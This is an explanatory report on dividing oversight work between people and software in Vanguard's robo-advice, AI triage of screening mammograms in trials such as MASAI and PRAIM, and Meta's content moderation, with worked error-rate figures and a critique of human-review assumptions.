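# Dividing oversight work between people and AI: evidence from robo-advice, radiology and content moderation

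## Three services in which people and software share decisions

In a hybrid service, software and people both contribute to what the customer, patient or user receives. Some online investment services combine an algorithm that manages portfolios with human advisers who talk to clients. Some breast-screening programmes use AI to help decide how many radiologists read a scan. Social media companies use software to remove many posts that break their rules, and send unclear posts to human moderators. A few terms recur in writing about all these services. The model is the software that scores, recommends or decides, whether it is a simple algorithm or a large language model. The reviewer is the person who checks or makes a decision, a case is one item to decide, and routing is the rule that determines whether a case goes to a person, the model or both.

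People who oversee AI systems study these services because an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself) can take far more actions than anyone has time to read. Somebody has to choose which actions a person sees, and screening programmes and platforms have made similar choices for years and recorded the results. The comparison is inexact in places. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual schemes for human oversight assume a classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) whose output goes to a person.

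### A client's portfolio

A 35-year-old woman who wants to invest $100,000 for retirement with Vanguard, the American fund company, would fill in a profile with her savings, income, tax status, expected retirement age and comfort with risk. According to Vanguard's *Smart technology. Powerful advice*, an algorithm uses her answers to pick a mix of low-cost funds and one of more than 1,000 "glide paths", which are schedules for making the mix more cautious as retirement approaches.

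The software then checks the account every business day. If the mix strays from the recommended one by 5% or more, the software rebalances by selling some of what has grown and buying what has lagged. If the 5% means percentage points and the recommended mix is 60% shares and 40% bonds, shares would have to rise by about 24%, with bonds flat, to reach 65% of the account and trigger a trade. Vanguard takes full discretion over the account, so trades do not need the client's approval.

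A financial adviser becomes involved if the client chooses the hybrid version of the service, which adds unlimited consultations. The adviser answers the client's more complex questions and helps her prioritize her goals. Vanguard's brochure describes this as an "opportunity to consult", so the adviser's involvement depends largely on whether the client gets in touch.

A mistake in robo-advice gives the investor an unsuitable mix of investments, with too many shares for money she will need soon or too few for money she will not touch for thirty years. The losses from excess caution build slowly. At 5% a year, $100,000 grows to about $432,000 in thirty years; at 4% it grows to about $324,000. After the first year the gap is only $1,000, which ordinary market movements can easily hide. Even after thirty years, she would struggle to tell whether the shortfall came from poor advice or chance.

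### A screening mammogram

In England, the NHS offers breast screening every three years. In most European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a practice known as double reading. According to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator should then decide whether to recall the woman for tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in such programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer.

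AI can be used at more than one point in breast cancer screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* outlines an arrangement in which software scores each examination for risk, sends low and intermediate scores to one radiologist and high scores to two, and gives the radiologists decision support as they read. This support can be marks on suspicious areas or a confidence score, according to the 2026 review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. The radiologists supply the clinical context and decide whether to recall the patient.

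Of every 100 people screened for breast cancer in England, 4 need further tests, and most of those 4 do not have cancer. According to NHS England's *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, the tests may include a physical examination, more mammograms, an ultrasound and a biopsy. A false alarm causes the woman worry and discomfort and takes up clinic staff time, but the tests usually show fairly quickly that she does not have cancer.

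A missed cancer can stay hidden for years, delaying diagnosis. According to Public Health England's *Breast screening*, about 3 in every 1,000 women with a normal result develop breast cancer before their next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers. The screening programme then reviews the earlier images to check whether anyone could have seen the cancer at the time. Few services work this hard to trace a mistake to the decision that caused it. Public Health England's *Interval cancers explained* reports that, of every 100 interval cancers reviewed, 80 had no sign on the earlier mammogram, 13 had subtle changes that most readers would have missed, and 7 had changes that most readers would have detected. The women in the last group should receive a formal apology.

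### A reported post

A Facebook user reports a post as hate speech. The post contains a word that has been used as a racial slur. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's *How technology detects violations* puts the number of reviewers in the thousands. Even 10,000 reviewers would each have to read 100,000 posts to cover one billion.

Software looks at reported posts first, and Meta lets it act, or decline to act, automatically on those it can analyse. Harder cases go to people, and Meta ranks them by how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Each moderator works through an individual queue. A person might be useful for judging a slur, for example, since one speaker may use the word as an insult and another may use it with pride about their own group. Meta's *How review teams work* describes giving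 moderators background on such words, and moderators can pass difficult cases to specialists.

Meta's *Appealed content* outlines what happens if the moderator takes the post down. The post's author gets a notice and can appeal, and the post stays hidden in the meantime. The next reviewer can agree with the removal, which ends the appeal, or disagree, which sends the post to another reviewer for a final decision. Meta also discloses there that it uses both people and technology to handle appeals and may not get through all of them in busy periods.

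The Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, gives the post's author further rights. Platforms above a certain size must explain a removal, state where applicable whether they used automated means, and accept complaints for at least six months. They must have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on those complaints and may not make the decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The person who reported the post has the same right to complain if the platform leaves it up.

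In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI would take on tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic content over the next few years (Meta, 2026). People would keep a key role in the most critical decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that by November staff were describing review teams at two-thirds or half of their former size. Meta denied that its moderation had broken down.

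When Meta wrongly removes a post, it silences someone who broke no rule, and the person who posted it finds out almost at once. A harmful post that stays up does harm as people see and share it. Meta finds out that it should have removed the post only if its software checks it again or somebody complains, and in a closed group where everyone approves of the post, perhaps nobody will complain.

### Counting mistakes

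A false positive is a case that a model or reviewer flags although nothing is wrong, and a false negative is one that they pass although something is. For every 1,000 women screened in England, Public Health England counts 8 cancers found at screening and 3 interval cancers, and NHS England's recall rate of 4 in 100 gives 40 recalls. Subtracting the 8 cancers from the 40 recalls leaves 32 false positives, compared with 3 false negatives if interval cancers are counted as missed cases.

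| Result of screening | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for tests | 8 true positives | 32 false positives | 40 |
| Normal result | 3 false negatives | 957 true negatives | 960 |
| Total | 11 | 989 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition, here 11 in 1,000, or 1.1%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that screening catches, here 8 of 11, or 73%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that screening correctly passes, here 957 of 989, or about 97%.

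With a base rate this low, accuracy is close to useless as a measure. The screening in the table gives the right result for 965 women in 1,000. A reader who called every scan normal would be right for 989 but would find no cancers.

How far anyone should trust an alarm also depends on the base rate. Of the 40 recalled women, 8 have cancer, or one in five. If the same readers, with the same sensitivity and specificity, screened 1,000 women of whom 100 had cancer, they would find 73 cancers and raise 29 false alarms, so about seven in ten alarms would be genuine.

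Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a miss. The table treats every interval cancer as a false negative, as does *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. But Public Health England classes 80% of them as true negatives, because the earlier image showed nothing. If only the other 20% count as misses, sensitivity rises from 73% to about 93%.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold score at which the service treats a case differently. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Calibration is a separate property of the scores. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 20% of the cases given a 20% chance of cancer turn out to be cancer. A model that gave every woman a score of 1.1% would be perfectly calibrated for the population in the table, but it could not distinguish women with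 cancer from those without it.

The same terms work for posts, with a rule violation in place of cancer, although people disagree about violations more often than pathologists disagree about tumours. The terms work poorly for portfolios because people can rarely go back later and sort the recommendations into right and wrong, so nobody can fill in the columns.

### The argument for a human reviewer

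A common response to a model's mistakes is to have a person oversee it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use, and found in them the hope that a person will catch mistaken or biased predictions. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green calls the belief that people can perform this oversight an "uninterrogated assumption".

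It is a reasonable thing to believe, all the same. Radiologists tend to err through lapses of perception, tiredness or distraction, while AI tends to err on images unlike those it learned from or where it lacks context, and *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* concludes that the two sets of errors overlap only in part. Suppose a model and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses were entirely unrelated, both would miss the same cancer only 1% of the time. If they missed the same cancers, the second look would add nothing. (The gain has a price: a clinic that recalls every woman whom either one flags also collects the false alarms of both.)

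Spelled out, the claim that a human reviewer corrects a model's mistakes needs five premises:

1. The person's job includes checking the model.
2. The model's mistakes reach the person.
3. The person recognises them.
4. This still holds as volume grows.
5. The person can and does change the outcome.

Anyone outside the service who wants to rely on the arrangement needs a sixth:

6. Outsiders can verify all this.

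Each premise depends on the one before it, so moderate weaknesses in several of them add up. In an invented example, a model gets 100 cases out of 1,000 wrong. Half of those mistakes reach a reviewer, who recognises 60% of them and changes the outcome in 90% of those. That corrects 27 mistakes and leaves 73. The reviewer also sees 450 cases that the model got right and wrongly reverses 2% of them, which adds 9 mistakes. The service ends up with 82 errors instead of the model's 100, a much smaller improvement than people might expect from the phrase "a human checks it".

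Human oversight is under strain at a different step in each of the three services. Vanguard says its advisers' tasks include answering questions and prioritising goals, which leaves open whether they also check the algorithm's choice of funds. A post that Meta's software wrongly leaves up may never reach a moderator. A radiologist reads several hundred scans a week and has to recognise the cancer in roughly one of every ninety. If the number of cases grows but the number of reviewers doesn't, reviewers must spend less time on each case or leave more cases unreviewed. According to Meta's description of its appeals process, a reviewer who thinks a removal was wrong cannot restore the post alone, because another reviewer makes the final decision.

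The three services differ considerably in what outsiders can check. The English screening programme reviews its interval cancers and will tell a woman what it found if she asks. The Digital Services Act requires platforms, except small firms, to publish yearly reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Vanguard promises clients access to an adviser in its brochure, but they cannot tell from the brochure whether the adviser ever looks at the algorithm's choices.

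## Dividing by task: what human advisers do in robo-advice

In breast screening, software and radiologists both look for cancer on a scan. Hybrid investment services instead divide the work by task. The software chooses and trades a client's investments, and the adviser talks to the client. Checking the algorithm is a separate task, which may not be the adviser's job.

### Who does each step

Vanguard's software uses a new client's profile to suggest a "risk attitude" on a five-step scale from very conservative to very aggressive, and she can accept it or choose another. In the version without advisers, which Vanguard (2021) calls "completely digital", the algorithm combines that choice with her age, marital status and expected retirement age to recommend a glide path.

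Under the service agreement with Vanguard, she also gives up the right to place her own buy or sell orders while the account is in the service.

Robo-advisers and human advisers both do tax work. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Advisory Tools at Schwab and Vanguard Spare Advisors* that robo-advisers at Vanguard and its American competitors Schwab and Betterment automate tax-loss harvesting, which is selling an investment that has fallen in value so that the loss reduces the client's tax bill. Human advisers handle questions that involve a client's whole finances, such as estate planning or the order in which to draw on several sources of retirement income.

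The hybrid version adds a human adviser. Vanguard (2024) warns that a client may qualify for several of its services that charge different fees but would put her money in "substantially the same portfolio". A client who pays more for access to an adviser may therefore be paying mostly to talk to one. Brookings' *Robo advice an effective tool to reduce inequalities* similarly describes advisers in hybrid services as explaining what the algorithm does and possibly helping with side decisions, such as whether to open a retirement or college savings account.

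| Step | Software | Adviser | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and risk | Suggests a risk attitude | Helps refine goals | Answers questions, picks a risk attitude |
| Choice of funds | Chooses | Explains the choice | Enrols the account |
| Rebalancing | Checks and trades | No routine part | Cannot trade |
| Taxes | Harvests losses | Discusses wider tax and estate plans | Supplies tax details |
| Market falls | Goes on rebalancing | Reassures | Decides whether to stay |

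### Matching clients to advisers by calendar

The most detailed evidence on what advisers achieve comes from Personal Advisor Services, an older Vanguard hybrid service. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied about 50,000 of its clients between January 2014 and March 2018. The same team reworked the analysis in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (2025). The average client was 64 and had about $758,000 in the service, so these clients were older and richer than most robo-advice customers.

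The team has ties to Vanguard. Greig works there, and Rossi and Utkus disclose in another robo-advice paper that Utkus worked there until August 2020 and that Rossi is an unpaid consultant with access to its data.

An algorithm wrote each client's financial plan and chose the portfolio. The client then had to book a call with an adviser, who explained the plan and finished the sign-up. Vanguard assigned whichever adviser was free at that time, while trying to keep workloads even. It did not consider how good an adviser was at keeping clients, so the matching was almost random. Clients of different advisers had similar wealth, portfolios and past returns. They differed slightly in age, sex and years with Vanguard, but adjusting for these differences barely changed the results.

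Every client in the study had an adviser, so the researchers could not compare clients with and without one. Instead, they compared advisers by the share of clients each one kept. A client who leaves lowers her own adviser's score, which could have made the comparison circular, so the researchers scored each client's adviser only on that adviser's other clients. They then split the advisers at the median score.

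| | Advisers who kept more clients | Advisers who kept fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clients still enrolled after one year | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Clients still enrolled after three years | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Clients leaving per month, after the market rose | 0.28% | 0.37% |
| Clients leaving per month, after the market fell | 0.30% | 0.51% |

The adviser mattered most after the market fell. In the month after a fall, 51 of every 10,000 clients with a less effective adviser left, compared with 30 of every 10,000 with a more effective one. After a rise, the figures were 37 and 28.

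Meeting records suggest that the more effective advisers did better because they spent more time with each client, 133 minutes a year against 115. Almost all of the extra time came from meetings they scheduled themselves, beyond the regular check-ins Vanguard required. When markets fell, the less effective advisers had to spend more time with their clients, but by then it was often too late to change the clients' minds. These clients also spent more time on Vanguard's website (467 minutes a year against 401), and those who left were more likely to say that they disagreed with the investment approach or wanted to manage their own money. Clients who left the more effective advisers complained more about costs and performance. The extra meetings may not have caused all these differences, since advisers who schedule more of them probably differ in other ways too.

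### Algorithm aversion

People often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, especially after they have watched the algorithm work. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms after Seeing Them Err*, named this tendency algorithm aversion. In their 2023 version, Greig and colleagues split it into three parts:

- **Disutility**: the client dislikes dealing with an algorithm, whatever it earns.
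- **Pessimism**: she expects it to earn too little.
- **Uncertainty**: she is unsure how much it will earn, so a bad month shakes her easily.

They turned this into equations. Call the algorithm's true quality *θ*, meaning the average return it earns above what the client would make without it. She does not know *θ*, so she starts with an estimate *m* and holds it with some confidence *τ*. Each month she sees an actual return *y*, which is a noisy sign of *θ*. If *p* stands for how informative one month's return is, her new estimate is

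*m* + [*p* / (*τ* + *p*)] × (*y* − *m*).

The fraction is the weight she gives to the latest surprise. The more confident she was at the start, the smaller it is. She leaves when her estimate of the algorithm's quality no longer makes up for her dislike of using it. (The equations also include a random term, because people leave for all sorts of other reasons.)

An adviser can reduce the investor's dislike, raise her first estimate or make her more confident in it, but cannot change *θ* in the equations. The researchers assumed that advisers do not improve the portfolio, and considered this a fair description of how the service worked.

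In the 2023 estimates, a more effective adviser cut the client's basic tendency to leave by about 23% and her reaction to a falling market by about 90%. The researchers attributed most of the 23% to clients disliking the algorithm less. They reasoned that experienced clients had already learned how good the algorithm was, so pessimism about its performance was unlikely to explain why advisers still made a difference to them.

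The 2025 version estimates the equations more fully and assumes that all clients start with the same expected return, which removes pessimism from the comparison. A client of a more effective adviser starts out as confident as if she had already seen about 20 years of returns, compared with about 12 years for other clients. A surprising monthly return therefore moves her estimate by 1/236 of the surprise instead of 1/141. She also gets more out of being in the service, regardless of its returns. This extra benefit is worth about 0.3% a year to her, roughly the fee, and accounts for around 90% of the total gain from having the better adviser. The researchers put that gain at 9.6% of the client's starting wealth, which is a very large figure to infer from small differences in how many people leave. They did not ask clients what an adviser was worth to them.

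Algorithm aversion is probably the wrong name for what Greig and colleagues measured. In the later estimates, even clients of the less effective advisers benefited from being enrolled, so on balance they did not dislike the service. Greig and colleagues also acknowledge that advisers might have the same effect on clients whose portfolios were chosen by people. The two versions of the paper also disagree about experienced clients, which weakens the reasoning about dislike and pessimism. In the 2023 results, these clients hardly reacted to market falls, but in the 2025 results they reacted to their own losses almost as much as newer clients did.

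Algorithm aversion also does not appear everywhere. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no sign of it in a preregistered online experiment where people evaluated answers to economic questions, although judging an answer is a much smaller commitment than handing over retirement savings. The finding that some advisers keep more clients than others does not depend on the evidence about aversion, because it comes from the almost random matching of clients to advisers.

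### What investors want from a person

Investors most want a person to deliver the personal parts of advice, such as feeling understood. Costa and Henshaw (2022), in *Quantifying the investor's view on the value of human and robo-advice*, interviewed 25 investors and 15 advisers for Vanguard, listed 42 things that an advice service does, and then surveyed 1,518 American investors with at least $100,000 to invest. Vanguard sells advice with and without human advisers, so it had a commercial interest in the results, but an outside firm ran the survey without revealing who had paid for it.

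Investors repeatedly saw four items from the list and chose which they most wanted from a person and which from software. Their choices gave each item a score for how strongly they preferred a person, with 100 as the average. Knowing the client and her retirement goals scored 220, and developing a relationship with her scored 218. Diversifying investments scored 32. Jobs that involve checking also ranked low: "validate the right decisions are being made over time" was 34th of 42, and preventing details or whole accounts from being overlooked was 40th.

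The survey also asked about each item separately, and 54% of investors preferred a person to validate decisions, while only 23% preferred software. Validation ranked low because investors want other things from a person even more. They preferred software on only five of the 42 items, including tax management and diversification, and never by more than 14 percentage points. The sample may partly explain these results, since 91% of those surveyed already had a human adviser, but the minority who used digital advice ranked the items in nearly the same order.

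Investors attributed 40% of a human adviser's value to portfolio management, 35% to financial planning and 25% to emotional outcomes such as trust and peace of mind. Among investors with a human adviser, 80% said they had peace of mind about their investments, but only 24% thought they would have it on their own. Among those using digital advice, 71% said they had it and 59% thought they would have it on their own. Peace of mind meant feeling that their investments were on track, which a client can feel whether or not anyone has checked.

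*Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* (Randall, 2026) reports similar results from a more recent survey of 2,123 American investors, which the accounting firm KPMG conducted and a securities industry association sponsored. Of these investors, 52% named advisers as their most trusted source of advice, up from 50% a year earlier. Among the youngest investors, the share who trusted AI most fell from 20% to 10%.

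### Whether the adviser checks the algorithm

The argument for human review first assumes that the person's job includes checking the model. Evidence from Vanguard mostly contradicts this for the choice of investments. Greig and colleagues tested whether the identity of a client's adviser helped explain her returns, after accounting for her age and the market. It made almost no difference, and they concluded that individual advisers play "virtually no role" in how clients' money is allocated.

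Their test would detect an adviser who regularly made portfolios safer or riskier than the algorithm specified. However, it could miss one who made a few portfolios safer and a few others riskier, because the changes would cancel out in that adviser's average. It could also miss corrections that all advisers made equally often.

Advisers have some room to make such corrections. In the older service, the client and adviser agreed on a plan, and Vanguard promised not to change it without the client's approval. In the newer one, an adviser can help revise the goals the algorithm uses. It is unclear how often this changes a portfolio, because the researchers report how long meetings lasted and who scheduled them, but not how many ended with a different plan.

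There is a good argument that these conversations still correct errors. The algorithm uses only the information the client has entered. Suppose a client enters 67 as her retirement age, then mentions on a call that her employer is closing her office and she will probably stop working at 61. The portfolio fits the answers she gave, but it is wrong for her. An adviser who hears this can get the age changed, and the software will then choose a different mix. Investors seem to value this kind of help. In Vanguard's survey, 55% wanted a person to gather information through a "personalised probing discussion", and 27% preferred software.

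An adviser can catch a client's wrong or missing answer if the two talk and the subject comes up. A fault in the algorithm is much harder to notice on a call. If the algorithm gave every client retiring at 61 too few shares, each portfolio would look normal beside the others, and the adviser would have little reason to question any of them.

Other people at the firm are better placed to find that sort of fault. Vanguard stated in 2021 that, for its service without advisers, salaried professionals were responsible for the methodology and none of its professionals directly managed individual clients' accounts. Staff in that position can compare thousands of portfolios at once, but they cannot hear about the closing office. The two groups could cover both kinds of mistake, but only if advisers can report patterns they notice and the methodology staff test for faults.

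Giving advisers more power over portfolios would not necessarily help. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) asked professional advisers to recommend portfolios for invented clients, and found that the recommendations strongly reflected the advisers' own investments, though less so among older and more experienced advisers. An adviser who can overrule the algorithm can correct its mistakes but also add new ones. Not letting advisers choose funds is a reasonable way to prevent those new mistakes.

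Reassurance may even make a bad algorithm harder to detect. Clients who leave after poor returns give the firm a crude signal that something could be wrong. In the study, the more effective advisers almost eliminated clients' tendency to leave after market falls. This probably served clients well, because selling after a fall is a common mistake and those in the service earned more on average than self-directed investors (who may have differed from them in other ways). But the same reassurance would also keep clients in a poor portfolio for longer. The number of clients who stay is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone is checking the algorithm.

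### The AI tools of 2026

Until recently, software in these services managed the portfolio and people did the explaining. New tools at Schwab and Vanguard now do some of the explaining too. Schwab's assistant Charley answers questions, brings up portfolio data and summarises market activity, according to Blake. In August, Schwab also launched an AI service in Britain that gives retail investors tailored comments on their portfolios, according to Investment Week's *Charles Schwab launches AI-powered portfolio insights capability in UK* (2026). Summarising the market is still very different from calling a frightened client and persuading them to stay invested.

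Vanguard's new tool for advisers, Expert Insights, analyses a portfolio and produces "client-ready guidance", according to the announcement carried by Vista.Today's *Vanguard Launches 'Expert Insights,' Equipping Advisors with AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis Expertise* (2026). It seems to be meant for advisers at other firms, who already send portfolios to Vanguard's specialists for analysis. Demand for that work has roughly quadrupled in six years. Vanguard was piloting the tool with selected advisers at launch, and Pulse 2.0's *Vanguard Launches AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis Tool For Financial Advisors* (2026) reported plans to integrate it more widely later in the year. An adviser who once got an analysis from a specialist would now get one from software, and would have to judge whether it was right before passing it on.

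Some tools can also connect to clients' accounts. In September, Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors, with Schwab's adviser division as the only partner that holds clients' assets, according to *Claude has entered the chat. Will tens of thousands of RIAs reply?* (Salinger, 2026). In October, Schwab described a trial that lets traders connect an AI model to its systems but bars the model from moving money (*Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*, EconoTimes, 2026), so preventing a bad transfer by the model does not depend on someone spotting it in time.

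*Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails* (Burton, 2026) reports that advisers are now moving from AI that drafts to AI that acts. Lisa Salvi of Schwab told advisory firms to set permissions and arrange human review before such tools touch client data. If firms follow this advice, someone at each firm will have to check what the software proposes to do for a client, which was never clearly the adviser's job when the software only picked funds.

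## Dividing by case: how AI triage decides what radiologists read

A screening model and a radiologist can do the same job, so a programme that has both must decide which scans each one reads. This is division by case, and programmes usually do it through triage, a rule that uses the model's score to set the order in which people review cases or how much attention they give each one.

Triage can change a radiologist's worklist in three ways. It can reorder the list, so that suspicious scans come first but people still read everything. It can cut the number of readers, so that one radiologist reads a low-scoring scan instead of two. Or it can remove low-scoring scans from the list, so that nobody reads them.

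Human review can correct a model's mistakes only if they reach a person, and under triage the most dangerous mistakes get the least human attention. If the model gives a healthy woman a high score, her scan goes to radiologists, who can see that nothing is wrong. But the scan of a woman with cancer who gets a low score goes to the back of the list, to a single radiologist or to nobody.

### What programmes use and what they may use

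Reordering is the mildest of the three, and it can easily achieve nothing. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested it on 93,326 chest X-rays in Britain in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays up the list. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without this change. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading an X-ray sooner probably doesn't help much if the patient then joins the same queue for a CT scan.

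AI triage may work better if the clinic also changes what happens after the AI scores a scan. In a study of American mammograms, the 2% of scans with the highest AI scores contained half of the cancers found at screening, according to AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*. A clinic could read those scans immediately and do further tests the same day. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* reports that women got a final answer sooner when a clinic used risk scores to speed up their evaluation.

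AI is already part of routine breast screening in the Danish Capital Region, Hungary and some American clinics (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The Danish region has cut its readings by 33.5%, about the reduction it would get if one reader instead of two read two-thirds of its scans. The Berlin company Vara (2026) says its AI powers more than half of Germany's national screening programme, where the rules require two radiologists to read every scan.

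Permission for AI to read scans alone is much newer. In September 2026, Vara received the first European certificate for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026). At least one radiologist must still read any mammogram that is not clearly normal (*IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*, Pixel Magazine, 2026).

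The certificate lets Vara sell the software for this purpose, but a programme that requires two readers would have to change its rules before using it that way. European law may also restrict this use. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, understand the EU's AI Act to require that people oversee AI decisions in health care. They add that nobody has yet defined oversight in this context, and that a future definition might allow software to read low-risk scans alone.

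### MASAI: one reader or two

The best evidence on cutting two readers to one comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software scored each scan in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe what happened next:

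| Score | Radiologists who read the scan | AI's marks on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | Hidden |
| 8 or 9 | One | Visible |
| 10 | Two | Visible |

There was also a special rule for the 1% of women with the highest risk. Radiologists recalled them unless the alarm was obviously false.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about nine-tenths of the scans went to one radiologist. For every 100 scans, 90 were therefore read once and 10 were read twice, which makes 90 + 20 = 110 readings. Double reading takes 200, so the rule should cut the number of readings by 45%. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the actual reduction in the trial was 44.2%.

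*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind them.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
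| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether using fewer readers would make interval cancers (those that appear after a normal result) more common. They had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more. They saw 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met their criterion, but it doesn't establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

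The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret because finding more cancers at screening raises it even if the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, stays the same. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93). With 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding those early is useful, but others might never have harmed the woman. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

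MASAI also cannot isolate the effect of routing, because the readers saw the AI's marks on higher-scoring scans. Removing a second reader is very unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the extra cancers more likely came from the marks, or from radiologists taking more care with scans they knew the software had rated highly. A third group of women, with the same routing but no marks, would have helped to separate these two explanations. The trial supports using routing and marks together, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. At least one radiologist read every scan, and Gommers said that the results do not support replacing radiologists.

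Reading is only part of a radiologist's job, so cutting readings by 44% cuts their total work by less. Hovda and colleagues estimate that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 4.5% of that working time. Each recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, much longer than a reading. If Norway's recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra recalls would take more time than the AI had saved.

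### PRAIM: a tag for normal scans and an alert for suspicious ones

The PRAIM study in Germany let researchers observe what radiologists do with scans that software has already labelled as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the study, which covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose between a viewer with Vara's AI and their usual software.

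Vara's viewer used two models. One tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as "normal" in the worklist. The other identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but the viewer showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged such a scan normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist then accepted or rejected it.

After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Part of the increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that does not always become dangerous, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too.

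The alert appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. The PRAIM researchers believe screening would otherwise have missed those cancers. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knows how often they were right to reject them, because a woman whose scan passes as normal has no further tests. The researchers plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

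People corrected the software much less often. Of the 154,891 scans in the AI group that the software tagged as normal, radiologists found cancer in 20. Human review should catch these mistakes, but to find those 20 cancers, radiologists recalled 1,905 women with normal-tagged scans. That is about 95 recalls per cancer found, compared with about 7 across the whole AI group.

Radiologists may also have missed some cancers because the software had tagged the scans normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds on one with no label and 99 seconds on one with an alert. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer to submit a report, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had tagged normal. That is nearly twice the rate in the AI group, but the two groups had only 45 such cancers in total, too few to tell whether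 the tag caused the difference.

The comparison is also weak because radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, sometimes after seeing the tag. Some read all the normal-tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. This moved suspicious scans into the comparison group and spoiled the original analysis plan.

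The researchers instead reweighted the data to balance the two groups by AI tag and by which radiologists had read the scans. Before the adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, against 6.0 in the other group, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Several checks supported the adjustment, but PRAIM's results depend far more on statistical methods than MASAI's do. Vara staff also co-wrote the paper.

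### GEMINI: seventeen workflows on the same scans

MASAI and PRAIM each tested one arrangement, while de Vries and colleagues compared 17 in Aberdeen, using the same 10,889 women screened in 2023. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's opinion. If the AI recommended a recall and the readers had decided against it, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed the case. These reviews took place during actual screening, and the researchers simulated most of the other workflows from the recorded decisions.

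Four of the 17 show the main trade-offs, compared with ordinary double reading:

| Workflow | Human readings | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 44% fewer | 5.8% fewer | 1 fewer |
| AI replaces the second reader only if both would pass the scan | 37% fewer | 12.2% fewer | Same |
| Two readers, plus a panel for scans that only the AI flags | 6% more | 11.3% more | 11 more |
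| AI replaces the second reader if both would pass the scan, plus the panel | 31% fewer | 0.8% fewer | 11 more |

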